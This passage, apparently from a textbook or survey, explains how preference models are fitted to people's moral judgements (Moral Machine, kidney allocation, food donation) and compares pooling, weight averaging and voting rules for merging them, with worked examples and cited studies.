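The computer estimates the group's average weights $m$, the spread and correlations $\Sigma$, and each person's weights at the same time. Because of the correlations, an answer about one feature also helps estimate the weight of another. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care a lot about pregnant women, a person's answer to a comparison involving an infant is evidence of how much they care about both. Kim and colleagues also replace the Moral Machine's characters with more general features, so that an old man counts as "male" and "old", and end up with 18 weights.

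They tested the model on Moral Machine respondents, using each person's first eight answers for fitting and the next five for testing. As the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128, the shared-distribution model became steadily more accurate. A model that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it didn't use other people's answers. The shared-distribution model also beat one that gave everybody the same weights, so even eight answers carried some information about how a person differed from the rest. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer dilemmas where the fitted model gave each option a probability near 50%. This suggests that small differences between the options' scores correspond to decisions people find hard.

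People with unusual views pay for this improvement. Take a single weight, for sparing the young over the old, and suppose that it has an average of $m = 0.5$ and a variance of $\tau^2 = 0.25$ in the population (the numbers are invented). About 16% of people then have a negative weight and would rather spare the old. Suppose also that one person's few answers, taken alone, give an estimate $b$ with an error variance of $s^2 = 1$. If the errors are normal, the best estimate under the shared distribution is

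$$\hat\beta=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,b+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,m = 0.2\,b+0.8\,m$$

Across the population, this reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.2. But for someone whose true weight is −0.5, the estimate will average 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3, which has the wrong sign. It will be positive about 93% of the time, compared with 31% for an estimate from their own answers alone. Only about 1% of the fitted weights will be negative, although 16% of people have negative true weights. A test of average accuracy would not reveal this problem, because most people hold the usual view.

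How much harm this does depends on how the developer combines the models. If the developer averages everyone's weights, the pull towards the mean cancels out, but if the developer counts one vote per model, nearly all the dissenting votes disappear.

More answers help, but even with four times as many, the unusual person's estimate would still average only zero. The developer can also keep the whole range of plausible weights for each person instead of one best estimate. If the assumed distribution is right, the probabilities that each person's weight is negative will average 16% across the population, so the developer knows how many dissenters there are, but not who they are. But the assumed distribution may be wrong. A normal distribution has a single peak, so if the public is split into two camps, the model pulls members of both towards a middle position that few of them hold.

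### Whether people add up weighted features

Everything so far assumes that a person's judgement is a weighted sum. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) checked this by asking people how they decide, in 20 interviews with members of the American public. The participants discussed which features of a kidney patient should matter, then explained their three choices. Flanigan and Si later searched the same interviews for signs of indecision.

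Many participants said their strategy was closest to giving features weights and adding them up, but they didn't give precise weights in response to any of the usual follow-up questions. Their explanations of particular choices were often less linear. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before considering it. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four took waiting time seriously only once it reached about five years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought children mattered only if the children or the patient were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. When a choice was hard, eight participants decided by a single feature, and four gave each patient points for the features in their favour.

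People don't always reason the way they say they do, and 20 interviews can't show how common each habit is. But a linear model misdescribes some of these rules. If someone cares only whether a patient has dependents, only the first dependent matters. A linear model gives each dependent the same weight, so that weight is too low for the first or too high for the others. It also gives a patient with five dependents five times as much credit as a patient with one.

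A developer who knows about this problem can easily fix it by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature. The rest of the model can stay the same, because the log-likelihood remains concave as long as the model is linear in its weights. Adding a feature for "young and has children" would handle the dependence between age and children. But people use different thresholds, and allowing for every possible one takes 8 weights instead of 4, even with only four features of three values each. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds another 24, and there are again too few answers to fit the weights.

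Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the transformations from each person's answers. Their two-stage model first converts every feature with its own function $h_i$, then adds up the results and compares the totals:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(x_i)-\sum_i h_i(y_i)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each $h_i$ may have steps and flat stretches but cannot change direction, so having more dependents can't first help a patient and then count against them. For real participants, the model may also let one feature change the functions for the other features. This feature is chosen by testing on held-out answers. The linear model is the special case $h_i(x_i)=\beta_i x_i$.

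Cousins and colleagues compared the two using data from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to make 60 kidney choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. After cleaning, the data covered two studies, one with 15 people who gave about 383 answers each and one with 40 people who gave about 330 each. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five people who followed rules like those from the interviews. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest.

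| Model | 15 people, 4 features | 40 people, 5 features | 5 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model beat the linear model on simulated people, whose answers came from thresholds and similar rules, but had no meaningful advantage on real people. This doesn't prove that real people add up weighted features, because most random pairs of patients aren't close enough for the exact shape of a threshold to matter, and a weighted sum gets those pairs right anyway. There may also be little room for improvement. Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time on repeated controversial comparisons, and no fixed formula can predict such departures.

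The two-stage model predicted one participant's answers correctly 78% of the time and the linear model 76%, but they described how the participant decided differently. In both models, dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. Only the two-stage model showed that the participant treated dependents almost as a yes-or-no question, and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. This difference could matter a lot if the rule is later applied to patients unlike those in the survey, or if the participant wants to check whether the model represents them. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried about this, saying "They don't think like me". Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether participants understand or trust the two-stage models.

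Some ways of deciding don't fit any model that gives each patient a score. Suppose someone simply counts the features that favour each patient, and higher numbers are better throughout:

| Patient | Decades of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A on two features out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. No scores can reproduce these choices, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. Cousins and colleagues prove that a model must compare scores if it meets three conditions. The order of the options must not matter, every probability between 0 and 1 must occur for some pair, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $z$ must follow from the probabilities for $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. The person who counts features violates the last condition. One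 of the five simulated people decided this way, and was the only one for whom the two-stage model didn't beat its rivals.

A developer may have reason not to reproduce such a cycle, since a person who noticed it might well regard it as a mistake. In that case, the score would be closer to their considered view than their answers were. Cousins and colleagues recognise that their conditions describe how someone might ideally decide, and that a model built on them may represent an idealised version of the person.

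Even if the linear model is good enough for kidney allocation, its accuracy here depended on having more than 200 answers to fit four or five weights. These results give no reason to expect 90% accuracy from a Moral Machine voter's 14 answers.

### Predicting votes with language models

All these models need a fixed list of features, which is hard to write for something like a policy proposal. A language model can use the proposal's text instead. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether this approach can predict how a person would vote. In their data, 267 Brazilians had compared proposals from a set of 67, taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The participants gave 8,719 answers, or about 33 each.

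Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants. Each training example described a person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and gave the proposal they had picked from a pair. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The best one, Llama-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right 69–70% of the time. An older, smaller model called BERT did no better than chance. The fine-tuned models generally beat the simple rule that left-wingers always pick Lula's proposals and right-wingers always pick Bolsonaro's. Combining the models' predictions with the real answers of a random sample also gave a better estimate of all the participants' preferences than the sample alone.

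The models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. These gaps remained when Gudiño and colleagues trained on equal numbers from each group, so they weren't due only to the sample containing more liberals. If such models voted on people's behalf, they would make more errors for some groups than for others.

These language models are old, and current ones might well predict more accurately. But any model prompted only with these demographic details would make identical predictions for two 26-year-old liberal men with master's degrees living in Rio de Janeiro, however much they disagreed about the proposals. The shared-distribution model starts from a similar guess based on other people, but moves away from it as the person answers more questions. A developer could get something similar from a language model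 by adding the person's earlier answers to the prompt, but this would not produce a short list of weights that the person could inspect or that the developer could average with other people's.

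## Merging the individual models into one score

People's models disagree, so the developer needs a way to combine them into one decision. An example with three people shows how much the decision depends on the method. Dana, Eli and Farah judge pairs of kidney patients who differ only in how urgently they need a transplant. Dana and Eli favour the sicker patient, each with a weight of 1 per unit of urgency. Farah thinks a kidney does more good in a healthier body, so her weight is −3. When the patients are one unit apart, the Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts that Dana and Eli will each choose the sicker one with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and Farah with probability $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.1%.

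| Method | Models consulted at runtime | Result for patients one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers and fit one model | 1 | Weight of about 0.15, so the sicker patient wins |
| Average the individual weights | 1 | Weight of −1/3, so the healthier patient wins |
| Keep a mixture of a few models | A few | 56% support for the sicker patient |
| Keep every model and let them vote | One per person | The sicker patient wins by two votes to one |

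Pooling and averaging both produce a single weight and run equally fast, yet they give the kidney to different patients.

### Pooling the answers

Pooling suits the Moral Machine data because each voter gave too few answers to fit a model of their own, but the 18 million answers together are ample for fitting a single set of 23 weights. Freedman's kidney-exchange study also merged people's views while learning the weights and, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, never applied a voting rule. With pooling, someone who answers 100 questions counts ten times as much as someone who answers ten, unless the developer corrects for this.

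If Dana, Eli and Farah answer equally often, and always about patients one unit apart, 56% of their answers favour the sicker patient. The pooled weight that predicts this percentage is about 0.15. If the patients are instead only 0.2 units apart, Dana and Eli choose the sicker patient 58% of the time and Farah 27% of the time, for an average of 48%. The pooled weight is then about −0.28, so the healthier patient scores higher.

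The verdict changes because people answer less consistently when the options differ only slightly, and how consistently they answer shows how strongly they lean. When the options differ greatly, everyone is nearly certain, so the answers show only which side each person is on. A pooled model therefore reflects how strongly people feel if most of the survey questions are close calls, and mostly how many people are on each side if most are easy, even if the developer intended neither.

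Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what pooling does with the disagreement it hides. At the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights,

$$\sum_z (p_z-\mu_z)(x_z-y_z)=0$$

where $z$ runs over the questions, $p_z$ is the model's probability of choosing $x_z$ over $y_z$, and $\mu_z$ is the share of answers that chose $x_z$. Suppose that the model decides new cases at random, following its own probabilities, and that the new cases resemble the questions. If people's values are linear in the features, each person's average benefit depends on the model only through the sum of $p_z(x_z-y_z)$. By the equation, putting $\mu_z$ in place of $p_z$ leaves that sum unchanged. So the pooled model serves each person exactly as well, on average, as a system that picks a random respondent for each case and copies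 their answer.

In the survey with patients one unit apart, copying a random respondent would give the kidney to the sicker patient 56% of the time. Always picking the higher score, with a pooled weight of 0.15, would do so every time.

The result also depends on the loss function, the measure of error that fitting minimises. *Differential Voting* (2026) treats fitting one model to pooled judgements as a hidden form of voting, in which the loss function determines how the judgements are combined. It constructs loss functions that correspond to classical voting rules.

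### Averaging the weights

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' weights, $\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\beta_i$. They would have preferred a summary model that reproduced the average of the voters' preference profiles, but they found no straightforward way to compute the best weights for it, because the Thurstone–Mosteller model has no explicit formula for the probability of a ranking. They matched utilities instead, where a utility is an alternative's score plus its noise.

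In voter $i$'s model, the utility of alternative $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\beta_i\cdot x$ and variance 1/2. The average of all $N$ utilities is also normal, with mean $\bar\beta\cdot x$ and variance $1/(2N)$. Noothigattu and colleagues look for the summary weights $\beta$ whose utility distribution is closest to this average. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It works out as

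$$\mathrm{KL}=C+(\bar\beta\cdot x-\beta\cdot x)^2$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\beta$. Setting $\beta=\bar\beta$ therefore gives the smallest divergence for every alternative at once.

This is a narrow sense of "closest". Averaging utilities centred on 1, 1 and −3 produces a single peak at −1/3, which none of the three people holds. Keeping the separate peaks as the target would not have helped, because the closest normal curve of a fixed width is always centred on the target's mean. The problem comes from using one set of weights for everyone and judging the fit by utilities, when what matters is which patient people would choose. With a weight of −1/3, the rule gives the kidney to the healthier patient, even though two of the three people disagree and the averaged probability of choosing the sicker patient is 0.56.

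### How much a strong weight should count

Whether that outcome is a mistake depends on what Farah's −3 means. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each person's score as their welfare, so averaging the weights amounts to maximising total welfare. They cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which shows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk and it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. On this view, if the sicker patient is chosen, Farah loses three units of welfare while Dana and Eli gain two between them, so the healthier patient should get the kidney.

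A large fitted weight shows that someone chooses consistently, not how much they care. Farah picks the healthier patient 99.9% of the time. She may care a great deal about health, or she may have a mild preference and always act on it. If she answered only a few questions, her weight may also be large because the fitting method didn't limit it. Harsanyi's theorem can't resolve this because it doesn't specify how much each person's utility should count in the sum.

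One remedy is to divide each person's weights by $\sqrt{\sum_j\beta_j^2}$ before averaging, so that everyone's weights have length one. Baharav and colleagues use weights scaled this way. The three weights become 1, 1 and −1, and their mean is 1/3, so the sicker patient wins.

Scaling also lets the choice of units change the merged rule's decisions, because the length of a person's weight vector depends on the units of the features. Suppose that Dana and Eli each give 3 points per decade of life gained and 1 per unit of urgency, while Farah considers only urgency and gives it −1. The scaled weight on urgency is 0.32 for Dana and Eli and −1 for Farah, so between patients who would gain equally many years, the merged rule favours the less urgent one. If the gain is measured in years instead, Dana and Eli's weights become 0.3 per year and 1 per unit of urgency. These weights describe the same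 preferences, but the scaled weight on urgency rises to 0.96 for each of them, and the merged rule now favours the more urgent patient.

Plain averaging avoids this problem, because changing a feature's units changes everyone's weight on it by the same factor. A developer who wants to scale can first convert each feature to a common measure, such as percentiles among the patients. The choice of measure then affects the outcome, and people's answers don't show which measure is right.

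Baharav and colleagues also propose the angular mean, the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to everyone's weights, whereas the ordinary mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. They designed it to give minorities a fairer share of the decisions. On their full datasets, the choice between the two means hardly mattered. The angle between them was 0.03° for the Moral Machine, 1.1° for food donation and 1.2° for kidneys. If differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction, two rules 1.2° apart disagree on 1.2/180 of all pairs, or 0.7%. When they kept only the two features that produced the widest spread of views, the angle in the food data grew to 22°, which by the same calculation means the rules disagree on 12% of pairs.

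Those comparisons use weights that already have length one, so they don't test whether scaling matters. Scaling matters little if everyone's weights point in roughly the same direction, since the average then points that way too, whatever the lengths. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people in the kidney and food data differed mostly in length, while Moral Machine respondents differed in direction. That would make scaling most important for the Moral Machine, where the few answers per person also make the lengths least reliable. But Baharav and colleagues' 137 sets of Moral Machine weights are only 21° apart on average, compared with about 60° for kidneys and food. Fitting errors may explain part of the discrepancy, because Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each participant's weights to that person's choices alone.

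### Keeping more than one model

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of $K$ models, where $K$ is small and each model represents a share of the population. Two models are enough for the example, one with a weight of 1 for two-thirds of the people and one with a weight of −3 for the rest. This mixture reproduces the 56% exactly and only doubles the computation at runtime. With a larger population, though, a small mixture would lose any view too rare to get its own model. Noothigattu and colleagues leave open how to find a good mixture and how to turn one into a decision.

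Letting every model vote preserves the most disagreement. Noothigattu and colleagues ruled it out for cars because it would take too long, but that objection now looks weak for models this simple, and a hospital allocating a kidney has more time to decide than a car whose brakes have failed. A Borda vote needs only the average probability, for each pair of alternatives, that a voter prefers one to the other. With ten alternatives and 23 features, computing the scores for all 1.3 million voters takes about 300 million multiplications, which a modern graphics chip can do in a small fraction of a second. A random sample of 1,000 models would usually estimate each probability to within three percentage points.

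A more serious obstacle is that 13 or 14 answers are too few to fit a good model, which makes the model's votes unreliable. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore fitted one Moral Machine model to each of 197 countries. They generated 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each and counted the alternative each model ranked highest as that country's vote. They also fitted a single pooled model to 100 answers from each country.

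The pooled model and the plain vote chose the same alternative in 84% of the decisions. Even with equal samples from every country, the pooled model mostly sided with the most popular choice rather than blending the countries' views in proportion. Chandak and colleagues also applied voting rules that divide decisions more evenly between majorities and minorities, and these rules chose differently. A developer who has kept only the pooled model can't use such rules, because they need the separate votes.

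A vote can ignore strength of feeling, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit on how much total utility this can cost under the Borda count. If voters' answers follow the Plackett–Luce model and the electorate is large, the best alternative provides at most

$$\kappa\,\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

times as much total utility as the Borda winner, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the answers respond to differences in utility. The limit is about 2.2 for $\kappa=1$ and 5.1 for $\kappa=5$. It is lower for noisier voters, which fits what happened in the survey of patients 0.2 units apart, where wavering revealed strength of feeling. Earlier work by Paul Gölz and colleagues found that the loss can come close to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, so there is little room to improve the limit there.

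### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Once the developer has a single summary model, there is no need to choose between Borda and its rivals. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that nearly all of them accept the same winner. Their theorem covers voting rules that treat all voters alike and have two further properties:

- A rule is monotonic if moving an alternative up in some rankings never hurts it or helps a rival. If the alternative was winning, it still wins, and any alternative that was losing still loses.
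- A rule is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike. If two alternatives trade places in every ranking, they also trade places in the result.

The Borda count has both properties. So do plurality, which picks the alternative with the most first places, and the Copeland rule, which picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. According to the theorem, if the rankings come from a Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, the alternative with the highest score wins or ties for first under every rule with both properties.

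The proof compares rankings in pairs. Suppose a Plackett–Luce model gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0 (the logarithms of 3, 2 and 1). In a population of 60 voters, it implies these numbers:

| Ranking with $a$ above $b$ | Voters | Same ranking with $a$ and $b$ swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 20 | $b, a, c$ | 15 |
| $a, c, b$ | 10 | $b, c, a$ | 5 |
| $c, a, b$ | 6 | $c, b, a$ | 4 |

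In every row, the ranking that puts $a$ higher has at least as many voters as its counterpart. In this case, Noothigattu and colleagues say that $a$ swap-dominates $b$.

A higher score always produces this pattern. Take any two utilities $u_1>u_2$. With Thurstone–Mosteller noise, the likelihood that $a$ has $u_1$ and $b$ has $u_2$, divided by the likelihood of the reverse, is

$$e^{2(u_1-u_2)(s(a)-s(b))}$$

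This is at least 1 whenever $a$'s score, $s(a)$, is at least as high as $b$'s. The other alternatives' utilities are the same in both cases, so adding up over all possible utilities shows that every ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as probable as its counterpart. A similar calculation works for Plackett–Luce.

Now suppose that some monotonic and neutral rule made $b$ a winner and $a$ a loser. We change the rankings of the surplus voters in each row (five from the first, five from the second and two from the third) by lifting $b$ to just below $a$, then lowering $a$ to where $b$ used to be. For example, $a, c, b$ becomes $a, b, c$ and then $b, c, a$. By monotonicity, $b$ still wins and $a$ still loses after we lift $b$, and lowering $a$ can't then make it a winner.

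But the two numbers in each row are now swapped, so the new profile is the old one with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Since $b$ won before, neutrality requires that $a$ win now, which is a contradiction. So $a$ must win whenever $b$ does. The alternative with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so it always wins, and the system can find it by comparing scores without holding a vote.

### When alternatives drop out

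A system that chooses from many different sets of alternatives should not change its choice because an option it rejected becomes unavailable. Noothigattu and colleagues call a combination of model and voting rule stable if, whenever alternatives drop out and at least one winner remains, the new winners are exactly the previous winners still available. They prove that Borda and Copeland are stable under both the Thurstone–Mosteller and the Plackett–Luce model. Under either model, both rules pick exactly the alternatives with the highest score, and removing some alternatives doesn't change the scores of the others.

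Swap-dominance alone does not guarantee stability. In an example from the same paper, 35% of voters rank the alternatives $a, b, c$ and 35% rank them $b, a, c$, while $c, a, b$ and $a, c, b$ and $b, c, a$ have 10% each. Here $a$ swap-dominates $b$, but under plurality they tie with 45% of first places each. If $c$ drops out, $a$ wins by 55% to 45%, so $b$ stops being a winner although nobody has changed their mind about it. (Neither of the two models could produce these rankings, because a tie in first places would require equal scores, and the vote between $a$ and $b$ would then be even.)

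### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns the profile that the summary model generates, which may be very different from the real voters' preferences. For Dana, Eli and Farah, the averaged weight of −1/3 implies that only $\Phi(-1/3)$, or 37%, of people favour the sicker patient, compared with 56% under the individual models and 67% in a simple headcount. Every voting rule the theorem covers would choose the healthier patient for the kidney, but only because it would be applied to the generated profile instead of the real voters. The summary model treats Farah's disagreement with the others as random noise around one shared score.

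With real voters, neither of two alternatives need swap-dominate the other. Take Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose rankings of four paths produced different winners under majority voting and the Borda count. Ana and Ben rank the paths $a, b, c, d$ and nobody ranks them $b, a, c, d$, so $b$ does not swap-dominate $a$. Chloe ranks them $b, c, d, a$ and nobody ranks them $a, c, d, b$, so $a$ does not swap-dominate $b$ either. Stability fails too, since removing $c$ and $d$ changes the Borda winner from $b$ to $a$. A mixture of two models can produce the same rankings, so the theorem doesn't extend to mixtures.

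### How often averaging agrees with a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the averaged model picks the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models. In simulations with ten features and five alternatives, agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew. It reached 96.2% with three alternatives and 94.7% with 20 features. With the models fitted to Moral Machine voters, agreement on 3,000 test cases was 98.2% for two alternatives and fell gradually to 95.1% for ten.

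The simulations tested averaging under easy conditions, because every simulated voter's weights came from a normal distribution around one common mean, so there were no opposed camps. In a very large population of this sort, the averaged model and the averaged choice probabilities always favour the same alternative out of two, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. The simulations therefore could not show how averaging performs when a majority with weak preferences is opposed by a minority with strong ones.

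The Moral Machine results are better evidence that averaging rarely changes the outcome, because the models were fitted to real people's answers. But the averaged model was compared with a Borda vote of the fitted models, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would actually have chosen together. The averaged model and the vote both depend on the same individual models, each fitted to about 14 answers, so a mistake in those models can affect both equally without changing the agreement rate.

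A high overall rate can also hide poor agreement on contested cases. When everybody agrees, averaging and voting give the same answer. Countries' preferences were very similar on random alternatives, so Chandak and colleagues had to generate alternatives specifically to produce disagreement. If most of the 1.8% of mismatches fall on contested dilemmas, the agreement rate on those dilemmas could be much lower than 98.2%.

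## How the merged rule decides a live case

A learned rule can have more or less power over a real decision. It could choose the outcome by itself, as Noothigattu and colleagues propose for self-driving cars. It could also only break ties between options that meet a more important goal equally well, or rank the options for a person who then chooses.

### Scoring the options that the law allows

Noothigattu and colleagues apply the learned rule only when neither a technical solution, such as scraping along a guard rail, nor the law settles the case. The car then compares the options' scores, using weights that the developer computed in advance.

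Suppose that the merged weights are −1 for each adult killed, −0.6 for each elderly person, and +0.5 if the victims were crossing illegally. The car has three paths left:

| Path | Who dies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Two adults crossing against the signal | −1.5 |
| $b$ | One adult on the pavement | −1.0 |
| $c$ | One adult passenger and one elderly passenger | −1.6 |

If the law forbids driving onto the pavement, the car rejects $b$, even though it has the highest score, and takes $a$. Removing $b$ doesn't affect the other two scores, so the car can apply the law before or after scoring. With the Moral Machine's features, scoring each path takes only 23 multiplications. The car doesn't need to hold a vote, since nearly every voting rule would accept the path with the highest score.

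Removing illegal paths works for laws that forbid an action. A law might instead forbid a reason for acting, as the German commission's proposal on personal features would. Path $c$ would then still be legal, but the car couldn't treat an elderly passenger's death as less bad than a younger passenger's. The developer would have to change the weights instead of removing paths. The developer also has to decide what the car should do if every path breaks some law.

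The scores depend on facts that a real car may get wrong. If the two pedestrians on path $a$ were crossing legally, that path's score is −2 and the car should have taken $c$. The Moral Machine's dilemmas specify such facts, so the tests that Noothigattu and colleagues ran on them are no evidence that a car could apply the rule on the road, or that any manufacturer has adopted it.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

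Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange finds swaps between such pairs. In the simplest swap, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Longer cycles are possible, but surgeons must perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own partner has received a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles to a few pairs. A matching is a set of cycles in which no pair appears twice, and a computer searches for the best one.

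Committees often decide which patients get priority in these searches. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the priorities from the public instead. They first asked 100 online workers which features of a patient should and shouldn't count. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by behaviour that affects health, such as drinking (53 and 5), and general health (44 and 9). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

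Freedman and colleagues gave each of these three features two values, which makes eight types of patient. They then showed 289 other workers all 28 possible pairs and asked who should get the kidney. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 pooled answers, in the form

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

This is the same model as before, where $p_i$ is the exponential of the score $r(i)$. The table orders the types by fitted weight. "Heavy" drinkers had five drinks a day before their diagnosis, and "light" drinkers had one a month.

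| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Weight $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | No major problems | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No major problems | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | No major problems | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
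| 70 | Heavy | No major problems | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The computer uses these weights only to break ties. It first finds $Q$, the largest number of patients that any matching can serve. Then it picks, from the matchings that serve $Q$ patients, the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Suppose two pairs could each swap with a third pair, but the third pair can only swap once. Two patients get kidneys either way, so the weights decide which of the two competing pairs takes part. If the choice is between a cycle of three pairs and a cycle of two, the computer always picks the cycle of three. Freedman and colleagues limited the weights to breaking ties because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

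They tested the method in 20 simulations of a kidney exchange, each covering five years of daily matching. With or without the weights, the exchange matched about 62% of all pairs. Without them, it matched every type at about that rate. With them, it matched the first three types in the table substantially more often and the last three substantially less often, so that the top type did nearly twice as well as the bottom one. (Freedman and colleagues had made no prediction about the two types in between.)

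Nearly all of this effect was on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are hard to match because type O patients can only take kidneys from type O donors, and type AB donors can only give to type AB patients. The exchange matched other pairs at similarly high rates under both methods. So whether a patient's age mattered depended largely on blood type, which none of the survey's respondents had considered.

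Noothigattu and colleagues regard the use of these weights as the method's main limitation. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the formula gives the young patient nine times the weight, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. But saving the young patient may not be worth nine times as much to society because, as with Farah's weight, people can choose consistently without having strong preferences. Nearly everyone would favour a patient who would live 11 more years over an otherwise identical one who would live ten. If 99% did, the first patient would get 99 times the weight for a benefit only a tenth larger.

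This problem, which Freedman and colleagues recognise, can change a decision even when two matchings serve the same number of patients. Suppose one matching serves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another serves two patients of the second type. The fitted weights favour the first matching, with a total weight of 1.003 to 0.473. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the types in the same order but fell from 1 to 0.993 in equal steps, and these favour the second matching by 1.998 to 1.993.

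In the simulations, however, patients of each type were matched at almost the same rate under both sets of weights, so the order of the types mattered, not the exact weights. That answers the objection as long as the weights only break ties. If the computer maximised total weight without first fixing the number of transplants, it could save one patient of the top type instead of four of the second type, or 300 of the bottom type.

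Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. They would first want to consult medical experts, involve patients, donors and surgeons, and allow more than two values for attributes such as age.

### Letting every model vote on food donations

At 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh food charity, employees called dispatchers decide which organisation gets each donation. A dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but dispatchers tended to choose whatever was convenient, such as an organisation they had used recently. The charity wanted to spread donations more evenly, but that might mean longer drives for its volunteers.

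Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with three employees, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. All but one were white, and 15 of the 23 completed every individual session. The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between possible recipients. The features included travel time, the number of clients, the local poverty rate, and how recently the organisation had last received a donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. Participants could then write their own rule by giving points to each feature, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models. Fifteen participants looked at their two models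 without knowing which was which, examined cases where the models disagreed, and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written.

For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of 50 new answers, and the written rules predicted 78%. The worst fitted model predicted 56%, while the same volunteer's written rule predicted 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted models, because many participants had updated them after writing their rules.

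People didn't always choose the more accurate model. A representative of a recipient organisation chose his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. One of the charity's employees had emphasised poverty and income in her written rule but travel time in her comparisons. She kept the fitted model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. How the developer asks the question can therefore affect which of a person's views is counted in the vote.

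When a donation arrives, each of the 23 models ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Lee and colleagues divided each group's share equally among its members, so each employee had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient representative or volunteer about three, and each donor about two. Nearly all participants, including donors, gave donors the least influence or tied them for the least.

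The software shows the dispatcher the 12 organisations with the highest Borda scores. For each organisation, it displays the score next to the maximum possible, the average rank from each stakeholder group, and any features on which the organisation is in the top 10%. The dispatcher makes the final choice. Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, which was often missing from the 12. This can easily happen because the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options.

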